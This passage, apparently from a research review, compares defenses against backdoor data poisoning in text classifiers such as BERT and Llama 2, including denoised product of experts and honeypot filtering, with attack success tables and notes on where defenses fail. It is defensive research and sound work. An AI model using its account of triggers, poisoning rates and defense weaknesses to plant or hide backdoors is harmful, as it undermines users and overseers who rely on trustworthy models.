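In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose *denoised product of experts*, a method for text classifiers that requires no trusted data. They train a shallow model, made from the first few layers of a language model, alongside the full one. For each class, they multiply the full model's probability by the shallow model's probability raised to a power β, then rescale the products to add up to 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy of this combined prediction, but they use only the full model afterwards.

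Suppose there are two classes, β is 1, and the full model gives each class a probability of 0.5 on a poisoned text. If the shallow model does the same, the gradient on the full model's logit for the false label has a magnitude of 0.5. If the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives the false label a probability of 0.99, the combined probability is also 0.99, and the gradient's magnitude is only 0.01. Unlike generalized cross-entropy, which reduces the influence of samples that the network has not fit, this method reduces the influence of samples that the shallow model has fit.

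The shallow model may not absorb every false label, and it may keep the full model from learning some easy clean texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore add one of four methods for noisy labels. R-Drop, for example, runs each text through the model twice, with parts randomly switched off each time, and trains the model to make the two predictions agree. To choose settings without trusted data, they treat texts as probably poisoned if the shallow model is confident on them and the full model is not.

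The table shows attack success rates for BERT on film reviews. The last column is for a model trained without poisoned data. That model also misclassifies some texts with triggers.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defense | Product alone | Product with R-Drop | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 5% | 98% | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| Fixed sentence | 5% | 99.8% | 18% | 13% | 22% |
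| Sentence structure | 20% | 96% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Mixture of all three | 20% | 97% | 28% | 13% | 21% |

With R-Drop, the defended model was no more vulnerable than one that had never seen a trigger. The method also worked on Llama 2, a much larger model, where attacks on the same reviews succeeded between 7 and 20 percent of the time.

Symmetric cross-entropy, another of the four additions, is a noise-robust loss that was tested at these higher rates. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, adding it to the product improved clean accuracy in 11 of 12 cases but raised the attack success rate in 9, mostly by small amounts. It seems to have helped with the noisy labels but done little against the backdoor, which the shallow model had to handle.

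Tang and colleagues use their honeypot in a similar way. They exclude from the full model's training any sample on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the full model's recent average loss. With 5 percent of the reviews poisoned, this reduced attack success from 100 percent to 7 percent when the trigger was a word and 23 percent when it was a sentence structure. The defense also worked when they used the fewest poisoned samples that gave the attack a success rate above 90 percent on an undefended model. Moving the honeypot from the first few layers to the middle of the model weakened the defense.

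Both methods fail in principle if the small model cannot detect the trigger, or if it learns the clean task just as easily. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not report tests at poisoning rates below 5 percent, and they tested only classification. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which applies the idea to images, found that its shallow branch learned the backdoor faster as the poisoning rate rose, and the defense still worked at 50 percent. Weak attacks were harder to separate from clean features that are also easy to learn, although the branch still learned most of the backdoor.

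### Methods and learning orders compared

Few of these studies recorded the losses of poisoned and clean samples separately. The table therefore lists tests with at most 0.5 percent poisoned data, or with cover samples, as late learning, and tests with at least 5 percent poisoned data and no cover samples as early learning. This is a rough guide, especially for pretrained language models.

| Method | Network fits poisoned samples late | Network fits poisoned samples early |
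|---|---|---|
| Small-loss selection | Tested: removes most poisoned samples if the cut is large enough | Inferred: keeps them and discards difficult clean samples |
| Generalized cross-entropy | Tested at 0.2%: success rates from 0.7% to 99% | Tested at 5% in a small text classifier: speeds up backdoor learning. Inferred for image networks |
| Dynamics-aware loss | Tested at 0.2%: success rates from 0.2% to 30% | Inferred: protects the backdoor |
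| Early-learning regularizer | Inferred: resists the false labels | Inferred: strengthens the backdoor |
| Isolating the lowest losses | Tested: misses nearly all poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 | Tested: finds most of them |
| Label and distance checks | Tested: success rates below 2% | Tested: success rates below 2% |
| Adaptive splitting | Tested: trusts many poisoned samples | Tested at 5%: average success rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 |
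| Denoised product of experts | Inferred: weaker if the shallow model does not learn the trigger first | Tested at 5% and 20%: close to a model trained on clean data |
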